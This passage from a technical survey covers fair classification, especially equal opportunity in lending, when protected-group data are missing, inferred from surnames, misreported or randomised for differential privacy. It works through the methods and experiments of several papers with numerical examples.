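$$\text{gap} \le \frac{2}{B} + 6\,\mathfrak{R}_{n_\ell q_{\min}/2} + 10\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(32k/\beta)}{n_\ell\, q_{\min}}}.$$

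Accuracy depends on the whole sample, while fairness depends on the people who report their group. The constants are again large, so with a smallest cell of 12.5%, the lender needs about 4.6 million of these reporters to bring the last term down to 0.05. By comparison, about 2,200 qualified reporters would bring the standard error of a fixed classifier's gap down to 2.5 points.

Mozannar and colleagues compare missing reports to randomised response, which also reduces the effective number of records. In the running example, true answers from one applicant in six measure the gap about as precisely as randomised answers from everyone at $\epsilon = 1$. The comparison applies only to precision, because the two-dataset game uses reporters' true groups without noise and does not provide differential privacy. The game also lacks the second step that removed the complexity term for randomised reports,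 which requires a report from every new applicant.

### When silence distorts the gap

Mozannar and colleagues let the chance of reporting depend on a person's features, label and group, because people do not stay silent at random. According to their Proposition 2, the true positive rate among a group's reporters converges to the group's real rate if, among its qualified members, reporting is independent of the classifier's decision. This holds even if the groups report at different rates. If half of the qualified applicants in group 0 report and a tenth of those in group 1 do, the lender expects 320 approvals among 400 reporters in group 0 and 12 among 20 in group 1, so the rates are still 0.80 and 0.60. The estimate for group 1 is less precise, with a standard error of 11 percentage points, because it is based on only 20 people.

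The measured gap is wrong when refused applicants report less often than approved ones:

| Group | Decision | Qualified | Share reporting | Reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approved | 640 | 50% | 320 |
| 0 | Refused | 160 | 20% | 32 |
| 1 | Approved | 120 | 50% | 60 |
| 1 | Refused | 80 | 20% | 16 |

The lender calculates true positive rates of 320/352, or 0.91, and 60/76, or 0.79. Both are too high, and group 1's is off by more because a larger share of its members were refused. The gap appears to be 0.12 instead of 0.20, and more data would not correct this error. If only 10% of the refused applicants in group 1 reported their group, the gap would appear to be 0.03. Below 7.5%, group 1 would appear to have the higher rate.

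In the table's example, the lender can correct the estimate because it knows everyone's decision and label. It can see that 50% of approved and 20% of refused qualified applicants reported their group. Counting each approved reporter twice and each refused reporter five times recovers the rates of 0.80 and 0.60. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on hiring, suggests this kind of reweighting when willingness to donate group data depends on observable features. The method fails when willingness also depends on the group itself. If refused applicants in group 1 report at 10%, the lender sees a combined rate of 16.7% among refused applicants, and the reweighted gap is only 0.05.

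Statisticians call data "missing at random" if non-response depends only on things the lender observes, and "missing not at random" if it depends on the missing value itself. The second case is usually harder to handle, but it can be the easier one for equal opportunity. A group-blind classifier's estimated gap stays unbiased when reporting depends only on group and label, even though the group data are then missing not at random. If reporting depends on education, which the lender observes, the data are missing at random, but the estimated gap is biased unless the lender reweights.

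If the lender asks for the attribute before deciding on a loan, being refused the loan can't discourage people from answering. But people with short credit histories may still be both less willing to answer and more likely to be refused a loan. Training makes the condition stricter, because it has to hold for every classifier the learner might choose. For a broad family of group-blind classifiers, the lender can be sure it holds only if reporting depends on nothing except group and label.

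### Guessing the missing groups

Lenders can also infer the attribute. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a standard method in US government and industry, estimates a person's race from surname and address. It starts with the racial make-up of the area and adjusts for how common the surname is in each group, on the assumption that surname and address are unrelated within a group. If 30% of an area's residents belong to group 1 and the surname is three times as common in that group as outside it, the odds that a resident with that surname belongs to group 1 rise from 3:7 to 9:7, a probability of 0.56.

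Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, tested a version that also uses first names against voter files from six US states that record race. They labelled voters as Black if their estimated probability of being Black was above 0.5. Depending on the state, 77% to 89% of those labels were right, but they covered only 30% to 52% of the Black voters.

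It is better to keep the probabilities and use them as weights, as LinkedIn does. With a weight $w_{ia}$ for person $i$ in group $a$, the estimated true positive rate is

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{TPR}}_a = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=1} w_{ia}\,\hat y_i}{\sum_{i:\,y_i=1} w_{ia}}.$$

The obvious weight is $\Pr[A=a \mid x_i]$, the probability of the group given the features. Mozannar and colleagues point out that this generally gives the wrong rate however large the sample. In the running example, suppose the only feature is a score that is high for everyone the base classifier approves. Group 1 makes up 160 of the 880 approved applicants (18.2%) and 240 of the 720 refused (33.3%). If we apply these shares to the 760 approved and 240 refused people who would repay, we assign 138 approvals and 80 refusals to group 1. Its estimated true positive rate is then 0.63 and group 0's is 0.80, so the estimated gap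 is 0.16 instead of 0.20.

The 18.2% is too high because it includes people who would default, and group 1 has a third of the approved defaulters. Among approved people who would repay, group 1's share is 120 out of 760, or 15.8%. If the lender uses the weight $\Pr[A=a \mid x_i, y_i]$, which also conditions on the label, it credits group 1 with 120 approvals and 80 refusals and gets exactly 0.60. Mozannar and colleagues prove in their Lemma 4 that these weights give the right answer in the limit. Features alone would be enough if people with the same features repaid at the same rate in both groups, or if the lender wanted to measure demographic parity.

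Surname and address methods don't meet this condition because they ignore the label and most of the features the classifier uses. A lender could estimate the right weights from the people who reported their group, if reporting is unrelated to group among people with the same features and label. Mozannar and colleagues leave open how to efficiently learn a proxy that meets the condition.

### Bounding the gap with a few true labels

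Elzayn and colleagues accept that the proxy is imperfect and calculate bounds on the gap. They need a probability $b$ of belonging to group 1 for everyone, and the true group for a small sample. For equal opportunity, let $D$ be the refusal rate among qualified people in group 1 minus the rate in group 0, which is the true positive rate gap. The first estimate, $D^P$, uses $b$ and $1-b$ as weights, as above. The second, $D^L$, is the slope of a linear regression of refusals on $b$. If $b$ is the correct probability among qualified people, then in large samples

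$$D^P = D - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(\text{refusal}, A \mid b)]}{\mathrm{Var}(A)}, \qquad D^L = D + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(\text{refusal}, b \mid A)]}{\mathrm{Var}(b)},$$

with every term calculated among qualified people. When both average covariances are positive, $D$ lies between $D^P$ and $D^L$. The first is positive if, among people with the same $b$, members of group 1 are refused more often. The second is positive if, within a group, people whose names and addresses suggest group 1 are refused more often. The small labelled sample serves to check these two signs.

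Suppose the 1,000 qualified applicants have only two values of $b$:

| $b$ | Refused in group 0 | Refused in group 1 | Refused overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 140 of 720 | 30 of 80 | 170 of 800 (21.25%) |
| 0.6 | 20 of 80 | 50 of 120 | 70 of 200 (35%) |

The first and last columns alone give the lender a slope of $0.1375/0.5 = 0.275$ and a weighted estimate of 0.069. The true gap of 0.20 lies between these two values.

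Elzayn and colleagues tested the bounds on models that predict whether people vote, using 150,000 voters per state and the true race of 1,500 of them. Allowing for standard errors, the bounds always contained the true disparity. They were on average 3.8 times narrower than bounds from a method by Kallus, Mao and Zhou, which consistently ran from −0.5 to 0.5. That method was designed for separate data sets, one with groups and one with outcomes, so its bounds cover every way the two could fit together. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) similarly computes fairness measures over all the joint distributions that fit the available data.

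The same idea works for training, where the program minimises error while keeping $D^L$ below a target and the covariances at their required signs. On Florida data, Elzayn and colleagues tried four targets, from 0.04 to 0.10, for each of three measures: demographic parity, false positive rates and true positive rates. The average disparity on test data met the target in all 12 cases. The two-dataset game of Mozannar and colleagues never met the target, and it was also less accurate for true positive rates.

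This comparison puts the game at some disadvantage. Mozannar and colleagues ran no experiment on partial reporting, so Elzayn and colleagues built that version themselves and had to guess a suitable tolerance. About 14% of the Florida voters are Black, so the 1,500 labels probably included only about 120 Black people who had voted. A true positive rate estimated from 120 people has a sampling error of about four percentage points, which is as large as the strictest target. The game's failure is therefore roughly what Lemma 3 predicts, and the new method does better because it also uses information about race from the other records.

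Each of the 12 successes is also an average over ten runs. In an appendix that corrects their main text, Elzayn and colleagues report that the covariance conditions held on the labelled sample in 81% of runs, and that $D^L$ stayed within its limit on the training data in 75%. The estimates bounded the true disparity on test data in 97% of runs. Their method does not provide differential privacy.

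### A few true answers and many randomised ones

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *When Fairness Meets Privacy*, consider the case where 20% of people give their true group and the other 80% use randomised response. Their method, FairSP, first trains a model to predict the randomised attribute from the features. It applies this model to the people whose true group is known, and averages the predictions for each group to estimate how often members of one group report the other. A second model uses these estimates to correct the randomised reports by predicting each person's true group. The classifier is then trained against two adversaries, which are programs trained to recover the true or corrected group from the classifier's internal representation of each person.

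A lender that knows $\epsilon$ can calculate the probabilities of true and false reports from the formula for randomised response instead of estimating them. The estimates are also unreliable unless the features identify the group. If the features carried no information about the group, the first model would make the same prediction for everyone, and FairSP would estimate that the reports were pure noise.

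Chen and colleagues prove that FairSP achieves equal opportunity if training finds the global optimum and if, among qualified people, the corrected attribute carries some information about the true one and is independent of the representation given the true group. The independence condition is hard to believe because the corrected attribute and the representation are computed from the same features. As written, the adversaries compare all members of each group, so defeating them would produce demographic parity. A lender that wants equal opportunity should train the adversaries on qualified people only.

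The experiments are more encouraging. These are true positive rate gaps at $\epsilon = 1$, in percentage points, averaged over five runs:

| Data | Ordinary model | Attribute deleted | Adversaries, no correction | FairSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| COMPAS | 12.9 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.7 |
| MEPS (medical surveys) | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.3 |

FairSP's accuracy was within half a point of that of the model without the attribute. On MEPS, however, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall for the positive class, fell from 49.9 to 44.4. The differences on COMPAS are within the variation between runs. In the first two columns, deleting the attribute did at least as well as leaving it mostly randomised in an ordinary model, a comparison missing from the studies of noise as a fairness method.

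FairSP's fairness on Adult stayed fairly stable even when only 0.02% of the training records, about five people, had true groups, so its advantage probably owes little to them. Chen and colleagues chose the people with true groups at random, whereas real volunteers select themselves. The 80% of people with noisy groups keep their $\epsilon$ guarantee, but the 20% with true groups have no differential privacy.

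### Other methods for incomplete group data

Most of the partial-data methods in the survey by Wang and colleagues train a classifier to guess the missing groups, and they differ in how they treat uncertain guesses. FairDSR applies the fairness constraint only to people whose predicted group is fairly certain. Those people may not be typical of their groups, so a small gap among them does not ensure a small gap overall. CGL assigns uncertain cases a random group, which shrinks the measured gap as randomised response does. FDVAE uses the known groups to separate group-related information from the rest of a person's data. APOD selects informative people and has someone identify their group.

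FairDA and MTL-Fair take group labels from another data set or a related task. Reckoner, the method in *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing* (Ni, Han and colleagues, 2024), uses no group labels. Ni, Han and colleagues found that on COMPAS, error rates differed between groups by at most 13 points where a simple classifier was least confident and by 35 to 37 points where it was most confident. Reckoner therefore lets a model that starts from low-confidence records influence one that starts from high-confidence records. This reduced disparities in their tests, but it cannot guarantee equal true positive rates for any particular groups.

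| Method | Group data for training | Differential privacy for the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dataset game | True groups for some people | None |
| Bounds of Elzayn and colleagues | True groups for about 1%, probabilities for everyone | None |
| FairSP | True groups for 20%, randomised for 80% | $\epsilon$ for the 80% |
| FairDSR, CGL, FDVAE | True groups for some, guesses for the rest | None |
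| APOD | True groups for some, more on request | None |
| FairDA, MTL-Fair | True groups from another source | None |
| Reckoner | None | Complete, since training never uses it |

Testing any of these methods requires knowing people's true groups. For example, *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) hides between 20% and 100% of the group labels during training but uses the complete set to judge the results, which a lender with missing labels cannot do.

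### Silence and privacy

Letting people leave the question blank does not provide differential privacy for any finite $\epsilon$, because a member of group 1 who answers truthfully gives a report that no truthful member of group 0 could give. Leaving it blank can also reveal information about a person's group. Suppose group 1 makes up 20% of qualified applicants, and half of the qualified applicants in group 0 report their group but only a tenth of those in group 1 do. Group 1 then makes up 31% of the qualified applicants who don't report. If everyone in group 0 reported, anyone who didn't would have to be in group 1.

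Randomised response hides a person's true answer, but the lender still sees who chose to answer. Survey software could hide that choice by submitting the result of a fair coin toss for anyone who declines. Each report would satisfy the $\epsilon$ limit, but the lender would no longer know what share of the reports was true.

In the central model, the data holder can treat "not reported" as another value of the attribute. The noise stays the same, and the privacy guarantee also covers whether a person answered. But the counts are smaller, so the same noise matters more. With 40 qualified reporters in group 1 instead of 200, the noise at $\epsilon = 1$ shifts the group's true positive rate by about five points instead of one.

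Inferring the attribute raises a different privacy question, because a lender may use names and addresses to assign a race to people who declined to state theirs. The lender then holds a file of racial labels, some of them wrong. Differential privacy does not prevent this. Chen and colleagues treat protection against inference as a separate and complementary kind of privacy, which randomised response does not fully provide. *Co-designing for Compliance* suggests estimating missing attributes inside a secure computation, so that nobody sees the individual guesses. The published totals would still need noise, as answers to fairness queries do.

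## When reported attributes are wrong at an unknown rate

Randomised response adds errors at a rate the lender chose, so the lender can undo their average effect. The rate of ordinary errors, such as false answers, typing mistakes and wrong guesses based on names, is unknown. The lender has to estimate it, or at least an upper limit on it, and assume something about whom the errors affect. The methods below aim to make a classifier fair despite these errors, but they do not protect anyone's privacy.

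### Tightening the tolerance

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, assume that errors occur at random within each of two groups, so that members of group 0 whom the file lists in group 1 are typical of group 0. Let $\alpha_1$ be the share of qualified people listed in group 1 who belong to group 0, and $\alpha_0$ the share of those listed in group 0 who belong to group 1. For any group-blind classifier,

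$$\text{gap between listed groups} = (1-\alpha_0-\alpha_1) \times \text{true gap}.$$

A lender that wants a true gap of at most $\gamma$ can therefore use any fair training method and set the tolerance to $\gamma(1-\alpha_0-\alpha_1)$. The multiplier for randomised response is a special case of this one.

Suppose 5% of the qualified applicants in each group of the running example misstate their group. Group 1 then appears to have 230 qualified members, of whom 40 belong to group 0, and group 0 appears to have 770, of whom 10 belong to group 1. The multiplier is 0.813, so the true gap of 0.20 looks like 0.163, and keeping the true gap within 0.02 requires a tolerance of 0.0163 on the measured gap. Most of this shrinkage comes from errors by the majority, group 0. If a random fifth of group 1 claimed to belong to group 0 and everyone in group 0 answered truthfully, the gap would still look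 like 0.19.

Lamy and colleagues take $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ from existing methods that estimate error rates using only the flawed data. These methods generally need some people whose features almost certainly identify their group, and credit files may contain few such people. A moderately wrong estimate does little harm. If 10% of applicants misstate their group and the lender assumes 5%, a tolerance meant to keep the gap to at most 0.02 allows a gap of 0.024.

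Lamy and colleagues tested their correction on COMPAS with 15% of the race entries flipped. It came close to the demographic parity targets and lost little accuracy compared with training on the true entries. Training on the flawed entries without the correction clearly missed the targets. The results for equal opportunity were similar.

### Rewriting the constraint with estimated error rates

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, extend the correction to more than two groups and to other fairness measures. They assume the lender has a matrix $H$, in which $H_{ij}$ is the probability that the file lists a member of group $i$ in group $j$. Let $\hat w$ contain the share of all records that are qualified people listed in each group, and $\hat u$ the share that are also approved. The estimated true positive rate of group $a$ is then

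$$\Gamma_a = \frac{\big[(H^{\top})^{-1}\hat u\big]_a}{\big[(H^{\top})^{-1}\hat w\big]_a}.$$

This is the same inversion as for randomised response, except that error rates can differ between groups. More than half of each group must be listed correctly. The training program requires the lowest $\Gamma_a$ to be at least $\tau - \delta$ times the highest, where $\tau$ is the target ratio and $\delta$ is a small allowance. A ratio of at least $\tau$ also keeps the gap within $1-\tau$. In the running example, the true ratio is $0.60/0.80 = 0.75$. Another constraint stops the estimated share of approved, qualified people in any group from falling close to zero.

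With high probability, the resulting classifier's training loss is no higher than the best fair classifier's, and its true ratio on the training data is at least $\tau - 3\delta$. The constants make this guarantee unusable, because the theorem requires hundreds of billions of records when there are 5% errors, ten weights, $\delta = 0.05$, and the approved, qualified members of the smallest group make up 10% of the records.

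The lender can estimate $H$ from a small sample of people whose true group it has checked. For demographic parity with two groups, Celis, Huang and colleagues show that the fairness guarantee weakens in proportion to the error in $H$. The guarantee for equal opportunity probably weakens similarly. If the lender in the running example assumes 5% errors when the actual rate is 10%, inversion gives a gap of 0.16, which is closer to the true gap of 0.20 than the uncorrected 0.13 is.

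Their experiments did not use true positive rates. On the Adult dataset, they changed the recorded sex of 30% of women and 10% of men. Their constraint raised the ratio of the sexes' false positive rates from 0.45 to 0.91, while accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.77. But they measured these ratios on test records with the same kind of errors, so the true ratios were probably further from 1.

### Errors that follow a pattern

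Suppose that half of the 80 qualified members of group 1 who were refused list themselves in group 0, and everyone else answers truthfully. Only 2.5% of the 1,600 entries are wrong, but the measured true positive rates are 0.76 and 0.75, so the apparent gap is close to zero. A correction that assumes random errors barely changes it.

*Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2021) protects against the worst possible pattern of errors in the protected attribute. It assumes an adversary who sees all the data and can change the attribute in any records they choose, up to a share $\eta$ of the total. This covers strategic misreporting as well as software that guesses the attribute and makes the same mistake for many similar people.

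The lender must know $\eta$ and a number $\lambda$. For equal opportunity, $\lambda$ is a lower limit on the share of all records that belong to approved, qualified members of any one group under the best fair classifier. Training then excludes classifiers that approve so few qualified people in some listed group that the adversary could greatly distort the group's rate. With enough records and $\eta < \lambda/2$, the classifier's error exceeds that of the best fair classifier by little more than $2\eta$, and the ratio of true positive rates is at least about

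$$\tau - \frac{8\eta\tau}{\lambda - 2\eta}.$$

A group-blind classifier avoids the $2\eta$ loss, because changing the listed groups changes neither its decisions nor the labels.

In the running example, the non-private fair baseline approves 160 qualified members of group 1, so $\lambda$ is 0.10. With a target ratio of 1, the guaranteed ratio is 0.92 if one entry in a thousand is wrong and 0.56 if five are. If ten are wrong, there is no guarantee.

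Better algorithms could improve the constant but not the dependence on $\eta/\lambda$. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that any algorithm that guarantees a fairness loss much below $\eta/(10\lambda)$ must have up to about 25 percentage points of extra error. Their proof applies to demographic parity and to classifiers that may use the group attribute. Their experiments covered demographic parity and false positive rates, but not equal opportunity. On synthetic data with adversarial errors, their classifier was significantly more accurate than an equally fair one based on inverting $H$.

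### Requiring fairness under every plausible grouping

*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives two methods that do not assume the errors are random but use more information about them than a single limit $\eta$.

Their soft-assignment method needs a small extra data set that shows how often people listed in one group belong to another. It requires the classifier to be fair under the worst split of the mislisted people between approved and refused applicants that fits these frequencies. In the running example with 5% errors, the lender sees 146 approvals among the 230 qualified people listed in group 1, and 614 among the 770 listed in group 0. Suppose the lender knows that 40 of the 230 belong to group 0 and 10 of the 770 to group 1, but not who they are. If all of the 40 were approved and all of the 10 refused, the true gap would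 be 0.29. In the opposite case, group 1's approval rate would be 0.03 higher than group 0's. Random errors would imply a gap of 0.20, so the simpler corrections depend heavily on the assumption that errors are random.

The other method, distributionally robust optimisation, needs only a limit on the total variation distance between the people listed in a group and its true members. The classifier must satisfy the constraint for every population within that distance of the listed group. Wang and colleagues use a group's error rate as the limit, which is valid only if errors leave the group's size unchanged. In the example, group 1 grows from 200 to 230, and the distance can reach 40/230, or 0.17, even though only 5% of people misstate their group. A safe limit is the larger of the share of true members listed elsewhere and the share of listed members who belong elsewhere.

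Wang and colleagues tested equal opportunity directly on Adult, with three racial groups and 10% to 50% of the race entries wrong. They required each group's true positive rate to be at least the overall rate minus a small slack. Both robust methods met this constraint on average at every error rate, whereas a classifier constrained on the listed groups violated it more as errors increased. The robust classifiers made more wrong decisions, especially those trained with distributionally robust optimisation. The test was fairly mild, since even the unconstrained model violated the constraint by only 2.3 percentage points.

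### Correcting a finished classifier with flawed groups

A lender may have flawed group data for past applicants but be able to verify the group of each new one. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* analyses the 2016 method of Hardt, Price and Srebro in this setting. The lender uses the flawed data to set the probabilities of overriding the base classifier's decisions for each group, then applies them to new applicants by true group. The gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate cannot grow if two conditions hold. Among people with the same label and true group, errors in the recorded group must be independent of the base classifier's decision. For each label, the two groups' error rates must also add up to at most 1.

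The theorem concerns equalized odds, but correcting only the true positive rates also works well in the running example. With 5% random errors, the lender measures a gap of 0.163 instead of the true 0.20 and approves 45% of the refused applicants in group 1. This raises the group's true positive rate to 0.78 and reduces the true gap to 0.02.

If the independence condition fails, the correction can widen the true gap. Suppose the lender refused 80 qualified members of group 1, and 60 of them report that they belong to group 0. Group 1 then appears to have the higher approval rate among qualified applicants, 0.86 against 0.74. To equalise these rates with the least loss of accuracy, the lender refuses 13% of the people it had approved in group 1, which widens the true gap to 0.28.

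The methods differ in what the lender must know and in how far they cover equal opportunity:

| Method | What the lender must know | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter tolerance | Share of each listed group that belongs elsewhere | Proved and tested |
| Rewritten constraint | Error rates between all pairs of groups | Proved, not tested |
| Protection against an adversary | Highest share of wrong entries, and $\lambda$ | Proved, not tested |
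| Soft assignments | How listed groups relate to true groups | Proved and tested |
| Distributionally robust optimisation | Distance between listed and true groups | Proved if the distance limit is valid, and tested |
| Fairness post-processing | That errors are independent of decisions | Proved only that the gap does not grow |

### Whether natural error counts as privacy

If a tenth of each group's entries are wrong, a member of the listed group is nine times as likely to have that entry as a member of the other group. Randomised response gives the same ratio at $\epsilon = \ln 9$, or about 2.2, but it protects people only because it flips entries randomly and independently for each person.

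Ordinary mistakes rarely meet this condition. Suppose 80% of applicants always state their group correctly and the other 20% answer at random. The average error rate is 10%, but the careful 80% have no protection at any finite $\epsilon$. An observer could also identify mistakes by comparing the file with other records.

The difference between an error rate and a privacy level is even clearer when attributes are guessed. A guess based only on surname, address and census tables would be the same whatever the applicant's own race. It therefore satisfies attribute-only privacy perfectly, even if it is right 90% of the time. When a lender states an $\epsilon$, it should count only the noise it deliberately adds.

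### Mistakes followed by randomised response

Mistakes made before randomisation do not weaken the privacy guarantee, but they bias the fairness estimate. Suppose 5% of the qualified applicants misstate their group at random, and everyone's answer then goes through randomised response at $\epsilon = 1$. The lender expects about 375 reports of group 1. Correcting for the privacy noise leaves the misstatements in place, so the lender estimates the gap at 0.163 instead of 0.20.

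If the lender knows the 5% error rate, it can divide the recovered gap by 0.813. Equivalently, it can correct for both sources of error at once by using a combined flip rate of 29.2% instead of 26.9%. The standard error then rises from 8.4 to 9.6 percentage points.

With 1,000 qualified applicants, ignoring mistakes in the reported attributes causes a bias of 3.7 points, which is smaller than the random error from privacy. With 71,000, the random error falls to about one point, but the bias is still 3.7. A large lender therefore has more reason to spend money on checking a sample of answers than on collecting more randomised ones.

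### A test on face images

FairSplit, a method for neural networks published in October 2026, shows what errors can do when training makes no correction for them. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, divide the numbers by which a network represents each image into two parts. A penalty pushes information about the protected attribute out of one part, and the classifier uses only that part. They trained it to predict whether people in celebrity photographs would be labelled attractive, with gender as the protected attribute, and then removed or flipped some of the gender entries:

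| Training data | Demographic parity gap (percentage points) | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no fairness method | 52.8 | 84.5 |
| FairSplit, correct entries | 18.3 | 80.4 |
| FairSplit, 30% missing | 28.0 | 81.4 |
| FairSplit, 10% flipped | 28.3 | 82.8 |
| FairSplit, 30% flipped | 53.1 | 85.5 |
| FairSplit, entries shuffled | 53.4 | 85.4 |

Flipping 10% of the entries did as much harm as removing 30%, and flipping 30% made the entries as useless as shuffled ones. Much of this is probably because the penalty measures a squared dependence between the representation and the listed gender, so random flips at rate $\rho$ multiply it by $(1-2\rho)^2$. That leaves 64% of its strength at a 10% flip rate and 16% at 30%, whereas removing entries at random does not systematically weaken it. Shkabrii and colleagues did not change the penalty's weight, so a developer who knew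 the flip rate might recover some of the lost fairness by raising the weight. They report this test only for demographic parity, so the effect of flipped entries on FairSplit's true positive rate gap is unknown.

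## What privacy costs in accuracy against a fair classifier without it

The theorems are mostly too loose to predict how much accuracy a lender loses to privacy, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Few experiments compare a private classifier with the non-private fair baseline at the same fairness gap. Most compare private methods with one another, and the most complete test of a central algorithm measures demographic parity instead of equal opportunity.

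### Two central algorithms on 2,000 records

Jagielski and colleagues tested both of their algorithms on Communities and Crime, a dataset of about 2,000 US communities. The task is to predict whether a community has a high rate of violent crime. They kept only the protected attribute private and set $\delta = 10^{-7}$. At each privacy level, they raised the tolerance $\gamma$ from zero and recorded each resulting classifier's error and equalized-odds gap, which gives a trade-off curve.

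The linear program, applied to a logistic regression, gave good trade-offs at meaningful values of $\epsilon$. It did much better than its guarantee, which allows 12 points of extra error at $\epsilon = 1$ for 2,000 records with 100 in the smallest cell. The learner and auditor game, which trained group-blind linear classifiers, gave good trade-offs only at unreasonably large values of $\epsilon$, above 100 according to Lowy and colleagues. Jagielski and colleagues publish the results as curves and do not say how many points of accuracy the classifiers lose to privacy.

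To argue that the game would work on more data, they imagine copying every record ten times. The effect of the noise depends on the number of records multiplied by $\epsilon$, and the rest of the game depends on shares of the data, which copying does not change. The trade-off curve for 2,000 records at $\epsilon = 10$ is therefore also the curve for 20,000 records at $\epsilon = 1$.

Copying the records does not itself protect anyone. Each community would have ten records, and the privacy bound for changing its group in all ten would be ten times the smaller $\epsilon$, which is the original value. The argument instead applies to a data set of 20,000 different communities with the same make-up as the first 2,000. Even 20,000 may be too few, since a classifier that needs $\epsilon = 100$ on 2,000 records needs 200,000 records to reach $\epsilon = 1$. The composition theorem behind the game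 also assumes that $\epsilon$ is below 1, so the largest values of $\epsilon$ are only nominal.

### DP-FERMI against other private methods

Lowy and colleagues trained logistic regressions with DP-FERMI on four tabular data sets, with gender as the protected attribute. Adult has about 48,000 records; Retired Adult, a newer version of Adult, has about 45,000; Credit Card has about 30,000; and Parkinsons has about 5,800. They averaged 15 runs at each $\epsilon$, from 0.5 to 9 for demographic parity and from 0.5 to 3 for equalized odds. They do not state $\delta$ where they describe the experiments.

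DP-FERMI gave better trade-offs than the earlier private methods at every privacy level. At equal accuracy, its demographic parity gap was on average 80% smaller than with Tran and colleagues' Lagrangian dual method, and the median reduction was 66%. For equalized odds, the average reduction was 97% and the median 90%. An 80% reduction could take a demographic parity gap from 0.10 to 0.02 or from 0.010 to 0.002, and the second change would matter much less to a lender.

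These percentages measure improvement over other private methods, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost by adding privacy. A method can outperform every other private method and still be much less accurate than the non-private fair baseline. For equalized odds on Retired Adult, Lowy and colleagues call the results initial and say they were still tuning the versions without privacy or fairness.

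They also trained a neural network with 1.6 million parameters to sort more than 20,000 face images into nine age groups, with ethnicity as the protected attribute. The earlier private methods were unstable and mostly predicted the same age group for everyone, while DP-FERMI gave stable trade-offs. However, $\epsilon$ ranged from 10 to 100, and even at 10, changing one person's attribute can make an outcome about 22,000 times as likely. The training also seems to fall outside the paper's privacy theorem, so the stated $\epsilon$ values would need a different privacy calculation to support them. With 15,000 training images and batches of 64, 150 passes through the data take about 35,000 steps, but the theorem requires at least 137,000 at $\epsilon = 10$.

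### Two group-blind starting points on Adult

Mozannar and colleagues tested the two-step learner on the Adult dataset (48,842 records), using logistic regression with gender as the protected attribute. For each of ten random splits, they trained on 75% of the records and tested on the rest. They applied randomised response to each person's gender, so $\delta = 0$, and measured fairness by equalized odds. Across the privacy levels, the two-step classifier had a smaller equalized-odds gap than the step-one classifier but was less accurate. Its accuracy improved as $\epsilon$ grew.

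Both classifiers learned from randomised reports, so the experiment shows how the loss in accuracy changes with $\epsilon$, but doesn't compare either classifier with a fair classifier trained on everyone's true gender. It also slightly favours the step-one classifier, which trained on all the training records, while the two-step learner had to divide them between its two steps.

A rough calculation shows how hard the second step is. About 24% of the people in Adult have high incomes, and about 15% of those are women, so the second step has some 4,400 high earners to learn from, of whom about 660 are women. If the true positive rate is around 0.6 in both groups, randomisation at $\epsilon = 1$ gives the recovered gap a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. Central noise at the same $\epsilon$ would contribute about 0.3 points.

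Khurana and colleagues come closest to studying equal opportunity under central noise. They kept only the protected attribute private, and at $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, DP Plug-in did better than the private linear program in three of four set-ups. For Adult, they plot the fairness violation against balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on high and low earners. These scores are not comparable with those of the other studies, because calling everyone a low earner is right 76% of the time on Adult but has a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

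The plot shows the two private methods but no non-private fair baseline. Its bands cover only a fifth of a standard deviation in the fairness violation, so they understate the variation a lender would face. A lender releases one noisy classifier, and its fairness violation can easily be a whole standard deviation from the average.

### Separating the loss due to fairness from the loss due to privacy

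Xue and Yu have the best design for measuring how much accuracy is lost by adding privacy to a fair classifier. They compare four classifiers: one private and fair, one only private, one only fair, and one neither. They protect the whole record and measure demographic parity.

The classifiers predicted income in the Adult dataset from age, type of employer and education, with gender as the protected attribute. Results are averages over 200 random splits, each using 70% of the 48,842 records for training. At every tolerance, the private fair classifiers made more errors than the non-private fair baseline, and the difference shrank steadily as $\epsilon$ grew. The private classifiers kept the demographic parity gap below the tolerance, so they did not gain accuracy by violating the fairness constraint.

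The pattern was similar in 40,000 law school records, where the task was to predict admission and race was the protected attribute. At loose tolerances, though, privacy also affected fairness. The non-private baseline's gap stopped growing once the tolerance was wide enough for the baseline to meet it without the constraint, but the private classifiers' gaps kept growing, though they stayed within the tolerance. At strong privacy levels, one group's predicted admission rate could fall close to zero while the other's rose above its non-private level. A lender that tests only the non-private model could therefore wrongly conclude that the private version needs no fairness constraint.

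Xue and Yu used simulated data to compare their method, CDP-Fair, with the best possible classifier. Without a fairness constraint, that classifier is wrong 10.6% of the time and has a demographic parity gap of 0.56. They trained CDP-Fair on 5,000 to 9,000 simulated records, with $\epsilon$ from 0.75 to 4 and $\delta$ between about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ and $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$. Its error moved closer to the best fair classifier's as they increased the number of records or $\epsilon$. The federated version's error rose when they divided 7,200 records among more servers.

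The experiments were slightly less private than the algorithms they tested. Xue and Yu used the exact group shares instead of noisy ones, both in the simulations and on the real data. On Adult at $\epsilon = 1$, the missing noise would have had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, so leaving it out can hardly have affected accuracy. They also chose a smoothing setting by cross-validation on the training data without setting aside any privacy budget for that choice.

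### Private results beside fair baselines

The table summarises the results, with gaps in percentage points. An asterisk marks demographic parity. "Group" means that only the protected attribute is private, and "no matching figure" means that the study does not report the accuracy of a non-private fair baseline at the same gap. The last two rows repeat results from the tests of the randomiser that minimises data unfairness.

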